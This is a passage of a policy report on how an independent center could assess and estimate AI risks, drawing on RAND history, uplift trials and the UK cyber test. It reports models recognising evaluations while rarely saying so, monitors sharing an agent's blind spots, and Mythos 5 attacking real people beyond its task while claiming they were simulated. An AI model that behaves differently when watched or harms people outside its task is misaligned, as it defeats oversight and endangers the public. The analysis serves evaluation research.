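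Publishing the details could help attackers before anyone replaced the weak systems, but secrecy also had drawbacks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government would name the affected standards or say whether the flaws broke them completely or only weakened the mathematical assumptions behind them. People online speculated that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026). By then, the Financial Times had reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) attributes that claim to two unnamed people.

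Official advice was also hard to interpret. On December 2, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, it joined two other agencies in denying that there was an "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had learned of the discovery from the United States, kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems. These positions may be compatible, since they cover different networks, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the finding.

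Few people are publicly known to have confirmed the finding. The British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He did not say whether British mathematicians had checked it or relied on the NSA. The NSA took the finding seriously enough to issue new guidance, but it has not described its own review. If the two companies found the same flaws, each result would support the other, but their statement does not make clear whether they did. No FFRDC or independent cryptographer has publicly confirmed the work.

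Anthropic handled a different discovery much more openly. In November it privately showed several cryptographers a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards, then published the work. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who advise on such discoveries in a personal capacity, published its own assessment the same day. The group concluded that the attack posed no practical danger to the standards because it would take more computation than attacks already known. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel 2026) praises the group but notes that announcing its existence before it had released anything fed the rumors.

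Some attacks are easy to check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret key. An attack that only makes code breaking somewhat faster is harder to confirm. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a computer can check the proof, but a human expert may still have to confirm that the theorem matches the real problem.

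Assessing the December finding requires people who can work in secret. A team with security clearances could repeat the attack on small keys, check the assumptions, estimate the resources needed to attack full-size keys, and list the systems at risk. It could then publish a page that names the reviewers and states how confident they were and how quickly users should act, without describing the attack.

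In 1993 the government did something similar when it invited five outside cryptographers, one of them from Sandia, to examine Skipjack, a classified cipher that the NSA had designed for the Clipper telephone encryption chip. In a short published report, they found no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking the cipher. Many critics remained unconvinced, partly because the reviewers had little time and relied heavily on the NSA's own analysis. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, and within months academic researchers found a theoretical attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. They found no practical way to break the full cipher, so the panel's conclusion held up, but their open study showed how narrow the safety margin was.

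The NSA may prefer to involve fewer people. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed the request. Such a team might prevent leaks, but if no one else checked the results, the NSA would control both the research and the review.

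### The price of clearance

Classified work has fewer readers, and most of them work for the government or its contractors. Outside physicists could find mistakes in the 1975 reactor safety study because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had published it. Similar mistakes in a classified study of an AI model could go unnoticed for years. Cleared reviewers can catch some errors, but a sponsor that chooses the reviewers may not choose its harshest critics.

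Secrecy also makes recruitment harder. Researchers build careers on published work, and many of the top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI researchers, estimated that only 37% of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022 earned their first degree in the United States. Some of the others have since become citizens, but many could not get a clearance. Cryptography has the same problem, with at least five of the 21 members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group listing only institutions outside the United States.

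A center can reduce these burdens by dividing the work. Uncleared researchers can develop test methods in public, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous questions, while a small cleared group runs the secret version of the tests. Part-time advisers also help. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the government since 1960, and many of its members have clearances but keep their university jobs. MITRE managed JASON's contract with the Pentagon for years.

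That arrangement also showed how easily a sponsor can end access. In 2019 the Pentagon's research office let JASON's contract lapse, and the group had to find another sponsor within weeks. The NNSA took over the sponsorship, followed later by another Pentagon office. Individuals have even less protection. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that an employee who loses a clearance generally cannot have an outside board review the reasons. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by people at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. Such cases may make analysts who need a clearance to work hesitate to deliver unwelcome findings.

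### RAND after the Pentagon Papers

A leak can endanger a whole center's access. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam, later known as the Pentagon Papers. The finished study filled 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages. The Pentagon made 15 copies and placed two at RAND, where each reader needed approval from at least two of three officials who had overseen the study.

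Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked on the Pentagon Papers, had a top secret clearance and received permission to read the full study. Beginning in October 1969, he carried volumes out of RAND's Santa Monica office, photocopied them at night with a former colleague, Anthony Russo, and returned them. Ellsberg had been vetted for his clearance, but vetting could not prevent him from later changing his mind about the war. RAND had also left the study out of its normal inventory of top secret documents at the request of the officials who controlled the study. The New York Times began publishing the papers on June 13, 1971.

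Within weeks, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird ordered the Air Force to take custody of RAND's classified documents, which gave the service that RAND advised control over the files its analysts used. Henry Rowen, RAND's president and one of Wohlstetter's coauthors on the bomber basing study, had helped Ellsberg get access to the papers. Rowen resigned within months, and Donald Rice, a budget official in the Nixon administration, succeeded him in 1972.

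RAND kept its Air Force contract. The lasting harm from the leak is hard to measure because the leak was not the only reason RAND's relations with the Pentagon changed. RAND had already begun to take on more domestic research, and support for defense studies was falling as the Vietnam War became less popular. The government could punish RAND without closing it, and still needed its analysts.

A center that tested AI models would have to satisfy many more owners of secrets. If one employee leaked a developer's model, every other developer might stop cooperating, even if the center's sponsor forgave the leak. The center could limit that risk by testing models on computers controlled by the developer or the government and keeping only the results. It would then need a firm agreement that whoever controlled the computers could not read its test questions or stop the tests partway through.

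## Turning an AI hazard into an estimate officials can use

An official deciding whether to field an AI system needs to know how likely a particular harm is, how bad it could be and how much a safeguard would reduce it. Even a center with good access starts with only some test results, a few incident reports and expert opinions. Analysts have four main ways of turning this material into an estimate.

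| Method | What analysts do | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Multiply the probabilities of each step in an accident | Which steps matter most | Guessed probabilities and forgotten steps |
| Controlled experiment | Give AI to some people and not to others | Whether AI helps an attacker | Few participants and old models |
| Capability test | Set a model a difficult task | What the model can do | Weak evidence of what it will do |
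| War game | Have people act out a crisis | Gaps in plans and authority | No probabilities |

### Multiplying the steps of an accident

Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear regulators adopted after long disputes, suits accidents in which several things have to go wrong. Suppose a power company lets an AI agent use its maintenance software. To cause a blackout, the agent must do something it has no permission to do, the monitoring system must fail to stop it, and the action must bring down part of the grid. If analysts put the chances of these steps in a given year at 10%, 3% and 3%, the chance of a blackout is:

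10% × 3% × 3% = 0.009%, or about 1 in 11,000

But nobody has good data on any of these steps. Suppose the analysts can only narrow each probability to a tenfold range: 3% to 30% for the agent's action, and 1% to 10% for each of the other two steps.

Lowest: 3% × 1% × 1% = 3 in 1,000,000

Highest: 30% × 10% × 10% = 3 in 1,000

The highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest, because three tenfold ranges multiply to 10 × 10 × 10.

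The analysts would be off by that much only if all three errors went in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some of them usually cancel out, and the likely spread is closer to 54-fold (10^√3). But errors about AI may well be related. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that one AI model is now commonly used to monitor another. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, it may have the same blind spots. The analysts therefore need to estimate the chance that the monitor fails when this agent has misbehaved, which could be much higher than the monitor's average failure rate.

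Officials can sometimes make a decision even when the estimate spans a thousandfold range. If the company would accept any risk below 1 in 100 a year, the whole range is acceptable and nobody needs to refine it. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the decision depends on which estimates are right, so it would be worth paying for better measurements. A second monitor that halved the chance of a missed action would also halve the total risk, wherever in the range the true figure lies. Comparisons between safeguards are often more reliable than the overall estimate, much as RAND's ranking of bomber bases was more reliable than its predicted losses.

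The method cannot include an accident that nobody has thought of. It also works best with parts that stay the same. Nuclear analysts could count how often a type of valve or pump had failed over many years, but an AI developer may replace a model within months.

### How many clean tests are enough

A center could narrow one of these steps by testing the agent many times. If the agent never fails, its true failure rate could still be above zero. With a failure rate of p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

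(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, an analyst can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%:

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

A bound of 1 in 100,000 takes far more work:

3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 clean tests

Even that may not be enough for a widely used model. An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks and performs a million tasks a day will fail about ten times a day.

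The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of the same question may provide little more evidence than one test. The rule also works better for accidents than for attacks, because attackers do not choose their requests at random and can keep trying until something works.

### RAND's experiment on biological attacks

Researchers can test whether AI helps attackers by giving it to some people and not to others. Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran such an experiment at RAND, using models available in the summer of 2023. RAND published their report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, in January 2024.

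In the main comparison, 12 teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an AI model. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. RAND added three teams with different backgrounds.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The judges who had given a plan its lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, and then all the judges scored it again. RAND combined the biology and security scores with a geometric mean, so that a good half could not make up for a hopeless one. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations:

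√(1.25 × 4.50) = 2.37

An ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with AI averaged 3.30, or 0.22 points lower. The p-value was 0.64, which means if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

With only 12 teams, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. RAND's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 points would be more than a fifth of the internet-only average.

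Differences between the teams also mattered more than access to AI. The best plan came from an extra team that was skilled at getting around models' safeguards, but RAND attributed the team's success to careful reading of scientific papers. Only four judges scored that plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Two extra teams that knew little about biology or AI also had a model, and they finished last and third from last.

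One of the two models also refused many of the teams' questions, so the result reflects those refusals as well as the information the models contained. An official deciding whether a company may release a model for anyone to download would care mostly about the information it contained, since users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody should treat RAND's findings as conclusive. RAND itself had warned that it had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and that later models might be more dangerous.

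Mouton and colleagues also report that 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years used a biological weapon. That is 0.017%, but their report gives it as 0.0001%, which is more than a hundred times too low.

### Biological studies in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025, other RAND researchers had reached a much more worrying view. After long conversations with three models from 2024, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argued that safety assessments gave too much weight to hands-on skill that people supposedly cannot learn from written instructions.

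The earlier of the two RAND studies compared AI with the internet, while the later one, by Brent and McKelvey, tested whether a model could give accurate guidance at all. Both studies could be right if the internet already contained most of the information the models gave. But Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group, and a beginner might not be able to follow even accurate instructions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried a series of tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Half could use the best AI models as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

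With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. Hong and colleagues therefore combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

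AI made a much bigger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology questions and computer tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better still when working alone, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could provide.

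For an official, the size of the effect matters less than what it does to the number of attacks. Suppose intelligence analysts expect ten serious attempts over the next decade, each with a 1% chance of success without AI:

10 × 1% = 0.10 expected attacks

If the laboratory trial's factor of 1.4 applied to the whole attack, the figure would rise to 0.14, with a range from 0.07 to 0.26. If AI also led twice as many people to try, the figure would double to 0.28. None of these experiments measured how many people would try, so an intelligence agency would have to estimate that separately.

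The trial's results appeared in February 2026, about six months after it ended, and by December the models it tested were well over a year old. A center could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready, then repeating the trial with each new generation of models.

### The British cyber test

Capability tests are faster because they need no human participants. On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had no deliberately planted way in and had stronger security than an earlier one that a model first defeated in April. The models were given a goal but no human help.

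*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months building the network.

It takes far fewer tests to show that a model can do something than to show that it almost never will. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would win 12 times out of 12 only about 5% of the time:

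0.78^12 = about 0.05

AISI can therefore be 95% confident that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. By contrast, 300,000 clean safety tests of the same length would cost about $50 million.

The conditions mostly favored the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that no security team was watching the network. One standard protection was off for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also smaller and simpler than most real ones. But a skilled human partner, better software tools or a larger budget might have made the models more dangerous.

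The results are still useful because OpenAI had a written threshold to compare them with. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI said its results supported that rating. A skeptic could object that a network without human defenders is not well defended. AISI could answer this by repeating the test with a security team on duty.

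### When the model suspects a test

The British test measured what a model can do when told to attack. Officials also want to know whether a model would do something harmful without being asked, and the usual approach is to put it in a realistic situation and watch. This works only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

That assumption is now doubtful. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and adjust its behavior. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended), according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技.

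Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it, and the model may have behaved the same way regardless. But suppose a center ran 300 tests without a failure and the model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of them. That leaves 12 tests in which it did not:

300 × 4% = 12

If suspicion changes the model's behavior, only those 12 tests show how it acts when it suspects nothing. Twelve clean tests support an upper bound of about 22%, not 1%. The 12 may also be unusual, perhaps because they were too simple to raise suspicion. More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, since the model would probably suspect most of those too.

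A center cannot rely on the model to say when it suspects it is being tested. In earlier British tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and mentioned this in 11% of interactions.

Bad behavior in a test is still important evidence, even if the model says it thought nothing was real. During one of AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking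 would harm real people. They advise testers to count such behavior as evidence of a failure.

Clean results are harder to interpret, so a center needs evidence from outside the tests. It could compare the model's behavior in tests with records of real use, or study the model's internal calculations for signs that it has recognized a test. Both require the developer's cooperation, which is another reason to settle access to logs and models before testing begins.

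### What war games can and cannot show

Some questions about AI depend more on people than on models. RAND has run crisis games since the 1950s, and in the 1990s it developed "Day After" exercises, in which players respond to a crisis and then discuss what the government should have done beforehand. It has used the same approach for advanced AI in a series called Infinite Potential.

In the series' Robot Insurgency scenario, participants play senior members of the National Security Council during a wave of destructive cyberattacks on the United States. They first have to work out whether the attacker is a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI system outside anyone's control. The usual responses, such as threatening retaliation, make little sense if no human is directing the attack. RAND concluded that the government needed faster ways to analyze such incidents, more resilient infrastructure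 and plans for communicating with other countries.

A game is good at exposing this sort of gap. Players may discover that nobody knows who can order a cloud company to shut down a data center, or that two agencies each expect the other to do it. Players can also surprise each other with possibilities they would not have thought of alone. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked at RAND and helped design crisis games, argued that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them.

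But a game's results are not probabilities. If four groups out of five decide to shut down the data centers, that does not mean a real president would do so 80% of the time, because the designers choose the crisis, the players know that nobody will die, and one persuasive person can change a whole group's decision. A game about an uncontrolled AI also cannot show that such an AI is likely, because the designers included it in the scenario.

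A war game can still be right about something important. In September 1964, senior American officials and officers took part in SIGMA II-64, a Pentagon game about Vietnam. In the game, bombing North Vietnam did not make it give up the war, and the United States became more deeply involved. President Johnson began sustained bombing the following March, with much the same result. The game gave officials good reason to question the assumption that bombing would work, though a single game could not have proved that assumption wrong.

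### The missile gap

Analysts with security clearances and years of experience can still make large mistakes. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a secret advisory panel warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959. The panel's first chairman, Rowan Gaither, had helped turn RAND into an independent corporation. Intelligence agencies also predicted a rapid Soviet buildup, and the supposed "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

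In August 1960, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have ready to launch by mid-1961. The CIA estimated about 150. The Air Force, which wanted more American missiles, estimated about 200, while the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, estimated about 50. After satellite photographs began to cover much more of the Soviet Union, the agencies cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers, still above the true number of about four.

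The agencies had disagreed openly, and their estimates spanned a fourfold range, but even the lowest was about 12 times too high. They had all started with what Soviet factories could produce. But the first Soviet long-range missile was huge, slow to fuel and hard to hide, and Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. Aircraft had photographed only part of the country, so the Air Force could always argue that the other missiles were in the areas not yet photographed.

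AI analysts could make a similar mistake by assuming that people will soon use a model for everything it can do. The British cyber result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a certain kind of network, but not how many criminals will get access to such a model without its safeguards or what they will attack.

### The fires that planners left out

American nuclear planners made the opposite mistake and underestimated a danger for decades. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden of Stanford University describes how they calculated the damage from a bomb's blast but left out the fires it would start. Their methods had grown out of the Second World War, when American analysts rated factories by how much explosive it would take to destroy them. Blast was fairly easy to calculate, but planners believed fire depended too much on the weather and on what was inside the buildings to predict.

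But leaving fire out meant counting its damage as zero, which everyone who had studied Hiroshima knew was wrong. In one of Eden's examples, a 300-kiloton bomb explodes near the Pentagon and starts a fire that covers 40 to 65 square miles. Officials who saw only the blast figures would have greatly underestimated how many people a nuclear attack would kill, and might have thought they needed more bombs than they did.

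In the 1980s, the physicist Harold Brode, formerly of RAND, led work on a method for predicting fire damage. The government nearly adopted it but dropped the effort in the early 1990s. Eden argues that the main obstacle was the planners' habits and expertise rather than the physics. Some specialists still thought fire was too unpredictable, but the estimates should have reflected that uncertainty with a wide range instead of leaving fire out.

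The cyber-only designation under Executive Order 14409 creates a similar risk, because an official could mistake the lack of a designation for a finding that a model is safe in general.

### Stating assumptions, ranges and disagreements

If the damage figures had come with a sentence explaining that they covered only blast, officials would have known to ask about fire. An estimate for an AI model should also begin with what the analysts counted and left out, which version of the model they tested, what tools it had and whether its safeguards were on. The center should put this information next to the main figure, because an official may never read the appendix.

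The estimate should also give a range and explain what accounts for most of its width. In the blackout example, measuring the monitor's failure rate to within a factor of two would narrow the overall range from 1,000-fold to 200-fold:

10 × 2 × 10 = 200

The official could then decide whether that improvement was worth the cost and the delay.

Rival teams can catch mistakes that remain when an estimate is given as a range, but only if they question each other's assumptions. In 1960 the Army, Navy, Air Force and CIA disagreed about the number of missiles, but all assumed the Soviet Union would build many. A more useful rival team would have started with the few missiles anyone had seen and asked why there weren't more. A center assessing an AI model could have one team look for the most harm the model could do, and another estimate how much harm is likely given who can use it and what defenses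 they would face.

Rivalry can also make an estimate worse. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its view of Soviet intentions. Most of its members already thought the agency was too optimistic. When they found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, they suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one that American intelligence had missed.

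Analysts who distrust every clean AI test could make the same mistake. Evaluation awareness is a good reason to give a clean test less weight, but such a test is not evidence that the model is hiding something. Before seeing the results, each team should write down which findings would raise its estimate and which would lower it. If a team can't name any result that would lower its estimate, the center should redesign the test or replace the team.

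## Staying independent of the agency that pays

A center with a sound estimate still has to deliver it to the agency that paid for it. If officials there dislike the answer, they can suppress the report, stop sending the center work or decline to renew its agreement. They may never need to do any of this, because they choose the question and can avoid asking one that might produce an unwelcome answer.

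### How sponsor capture works

A sponsor first influences a research center by choosing what it studies. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Research* (2019), the Defense Department's five study and analysis centers began about 600 projects a year for the department, which had requested about 93% of them. That leaves about eight projects a year per center that originated elsewhere. This alone does not show that the department has captured the centers, since they exist to serve it. The Air Force also requested the bomber basing study, but it let RAND change the question.

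The sponsor also approves each task and ranks the requests. Because staff time is capped each year, a sponsor can avoid an awkward study without refusing it, by ranking it below more urgent work until the year's allowance runs out.

The sponsor has further power at renewal because it must justify each contract it awards without competition. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) found that more than half of these justifications cited the center's independence, and more than half cited its understanding of the sponsor's needs. A center can have both qualities, but a sponsor will notice a lack of understanding much more easily than a lack of independence.

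Sponsors can restrict publication even when a study contains no secrets. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reports that the Department of Agriculture refused to release the JASON science panel's unclassified 2016 report on crop production. The department's lawyers said the report was part of its internal deliberations. When only the sponsor has a report, the sponsor can quote the convenient parts without anyone being able to check the rest.

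The last influence is hard to separate from expertise. Analysts who spend twenty years on one agency's problems learn its vocabulary, make friends there and come to see its rivals as obstacles. This closeness helps them give practical advice, but it can also stop them from asking whether the agency should be doing what they are helping it do.

Pressure to change a finding usually leaves some evidence, such as an altered draft or an angry analyst, but there is no such evidence when nobody commissions the study in the first place. Suppose the Pentagon wants to use an AI agent to manage military supplies and asks a center which of three products completes the most tasks. The center tests them fairly and reports the winner. If nobody asked whether operators could stop the agent partway through a task, Pentagon officials could receive an honest report and still not learn the most important fact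 about the product. An investigator who compared the draft with the final version would not detect the omission, because both versions would have it.

### RAND's trouble with the Air Force and the Senate

For most of the 1950s, RAND depended on the Air Force. When Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, he hired several RAND analysts, including Charles Hitch, the head of its economics department, who became the Pentagon's comptroller. They used RAND's methods to question the services' programs. McNamara refused to put the B-70, a bomber the Air Force badly wanted, into full production. RAND itself was taking on more work for McNamara's office.

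Air Force leaders complained that RAND was using knowledge their service had paid for to help the people cutting Air Force programs. RAND had appealed to General Thomas White over the bomber bases in 1953. In 1963, after he had retired, White wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that he distrusted the "tree-full-of-owls type" of defense intellectual.

RAND kept both clients, and the second made it less dependent on the first. But the Air Force had shared its plans with RAND because it expected RAND to take its side. A center that advises two rivals risks losing the candor of both, and the Air Force's candor had made the basing study possible.

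Congress can also restrict a center's research. *Strategic Surrender* (1958), by Paul Kecskemeti of RAND, examined how France, Italy, Germany and Japan surrendered in the Second World War. It argued that demanding unconditional surrender could prolong a war by giving the losing side less reason to stop fighting. Press reports misrepresented the book as a government study of how the United States might surrender. In August 1958 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to bar federal money for any such study, and the ban became law.

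The vote did not change any finding, and people could still buy the book. But it probably discouraged later proposals, though nobody can count the studies that were never proposed. After 1958, an analyst studying how to end a nuclear war before it destroyed both countries had to consider how the work would sound in the Senate as well as what terms each side might accept. Research on AI could meet the same reaction. If a study examined how the government would operate after losing control of an AI system, a senator could easily describe it as planning for defeat.

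### Two readings of the Viet Cong interviews

The best-known accusation that RAND told a client what it wanted to hear is about its research on the Vietnam War. In 1964 RAND began interviewing prisoners and defectors from the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, for the Secretary of Defense's office. Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, who ran the first round of about 145 interviews, described the Viet Cong as disciplined, committed and hard to break.

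Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on the Soviet Union, took over the project at the end of that year. He soon reported that air and artillery attacks were damaging the guerrillas' morale. He thought villagers often blamed the Viet Cong for drawing fire onto their homes. He favored using more air power, and personally briefed McNamara and generals in Saigon. McNamara liked the work enough to approve a much larger budget.

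Other RAND analysts read the same transcripts and disagreed with Gouré. Konrad Kellen concluded that the enemy's soldiers were very unlikely to give up. Some colleagues accused Gouré of selecting the passages that suited his argument, and RAND eventually replaced him as head of the project. By the end of 1968, the project's teams had conducted about 2,400 interviews.

The interviews contained good evidence about what the war was like for the interviewees. Many described hunger, illness and fear of aircraft, and some gave these as reasons for deserting. Defections rose in 1965 and 1966, which fitted Gouré's view.

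But the interviews could not show that the Viet Cong as a whole were close to collapse. Defectors have already given up, so they will report low morale even if everyone they left behind is determined to fight. Prisoners were speaking to people connected with their captors and had reason to be agreeable. The project had no comparable sample of guerrillas who were still fighting. The transcripts also could not show whether the Viet Cong could replace their losses, and they did replace them for years.

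The interviews also had less influence on the bombing than some accounts suggest. Gouré had been in charge for only a few months when sustained bombing of North Vietnam began, and most of his evidence concerned attacks in the South.

It is not clear that anyone told Gouré what to find, and he may well have believed his own findings. The pressure could have come from how the audience responded. RAND produced a gloomy reading and a hopeful one from the same kind of evidence, and the hopeful one got the meetings and the money. A center can prevent some of this by sending the official both readings in one document, with the number of interviews that support each. RAND did publish a critical account of the episode, *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010) by Mai Elliott, who had worked on the interviews in Saigon, but only 35 years after the war ended.

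### Contracts and offices cut since 2019

Recent disputes have mostly been about whether the government wants certain analysts at all, rather than what those analysts found.

The Pentagon contract that JASON lost in 2019 had allowed any federal agency to order a study. The Pentagon had been preparing a replacement since November 2018. On March 28, days before the old contract expired, it canceled the competition and offered to pay for a single study instead. The office responsible would not explain the decision, and an official who knew the contract well told Aftergood that they did not know the reason.

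There is no evidence that the Pentagon was punishing JASON for a finding. But the decision could have stopped JASON's work for the Census Bureau, the CIA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, because all of the panel's customers depended on the Pentagon's contract. JASON survived because the nuclear agency moved within a month to take over the contract.

The Office of Net Assessment was a government office rather than a research center, but it paid outside analysts to study threats and opportunities 20 to 30 years ahead. On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to reassign the office's staff and end all its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. He gave his deputy 30 days to write a plan for rebuilding the office to fit the secretary's priorities.

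A month earlier, Senator Chuck Grassley had accused the office of wasting money and neglecting its mission, complaints that had nothing to do with unwelcome findings. Still, the order to end the contracts applied to outside researchers immediately, while the new office was only a plan. The old office was also one of the few Pentagon customers for research on the distant future, such as how AI might change the balance of power over two decades.

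Hegseth's next cut directly affected an FFRDC. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it doubted what the Pentagon told it about how well new weapons worked. The office was evaluating over 230 weapons when Hegseth cut its civilian staff from 118 to 30 on May 27, 2025, and ended its contractor support. He called much of its work "redundant" and said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

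The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) had supplied much of the testing office's technical expertise. Its president, Norton Schwartz, told employees that the Pentagon had ended every task IDA did for the office and that IDA could not keep all its current staff, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. IDA's leaders had considered this an "unlikely event". Other clients kept IDA in business, but none could commission the same work because they lacked the testing office's legal duty.

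In October 2025, RAND also laid off 192 people, more than 11% of its staff. A spokesman said RAND was returning to the staffing levels of a few years earlier, according to *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (Casuso, 2025). RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year that ended just before the layoffs show that revenue from contracts and grants stayed at about $426 million, while expenses rose 17%, from $465 million to $544 million. These figures are consistent with RAND having grown faster than its contracts, but the accounts do not establish why it cut jobs, and nothing in them suggests that an agency was punishing it. They do show that RAND depends heavily on federal agencies, which supplied 92% of its American contract and grant revenue, up from 89% the year before.

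Hegseth ordered a broader review in January 2026. Over 90 days, Pentagon staff studied almost 90 laboratories and research centers and visited 30 of them, including three of the department's ten FFRDCs. An independent panel also contributed. The reviewers called the system "fundamentally sound" and found that the evidence did not support closing or merging its institutions, according to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* (2026).

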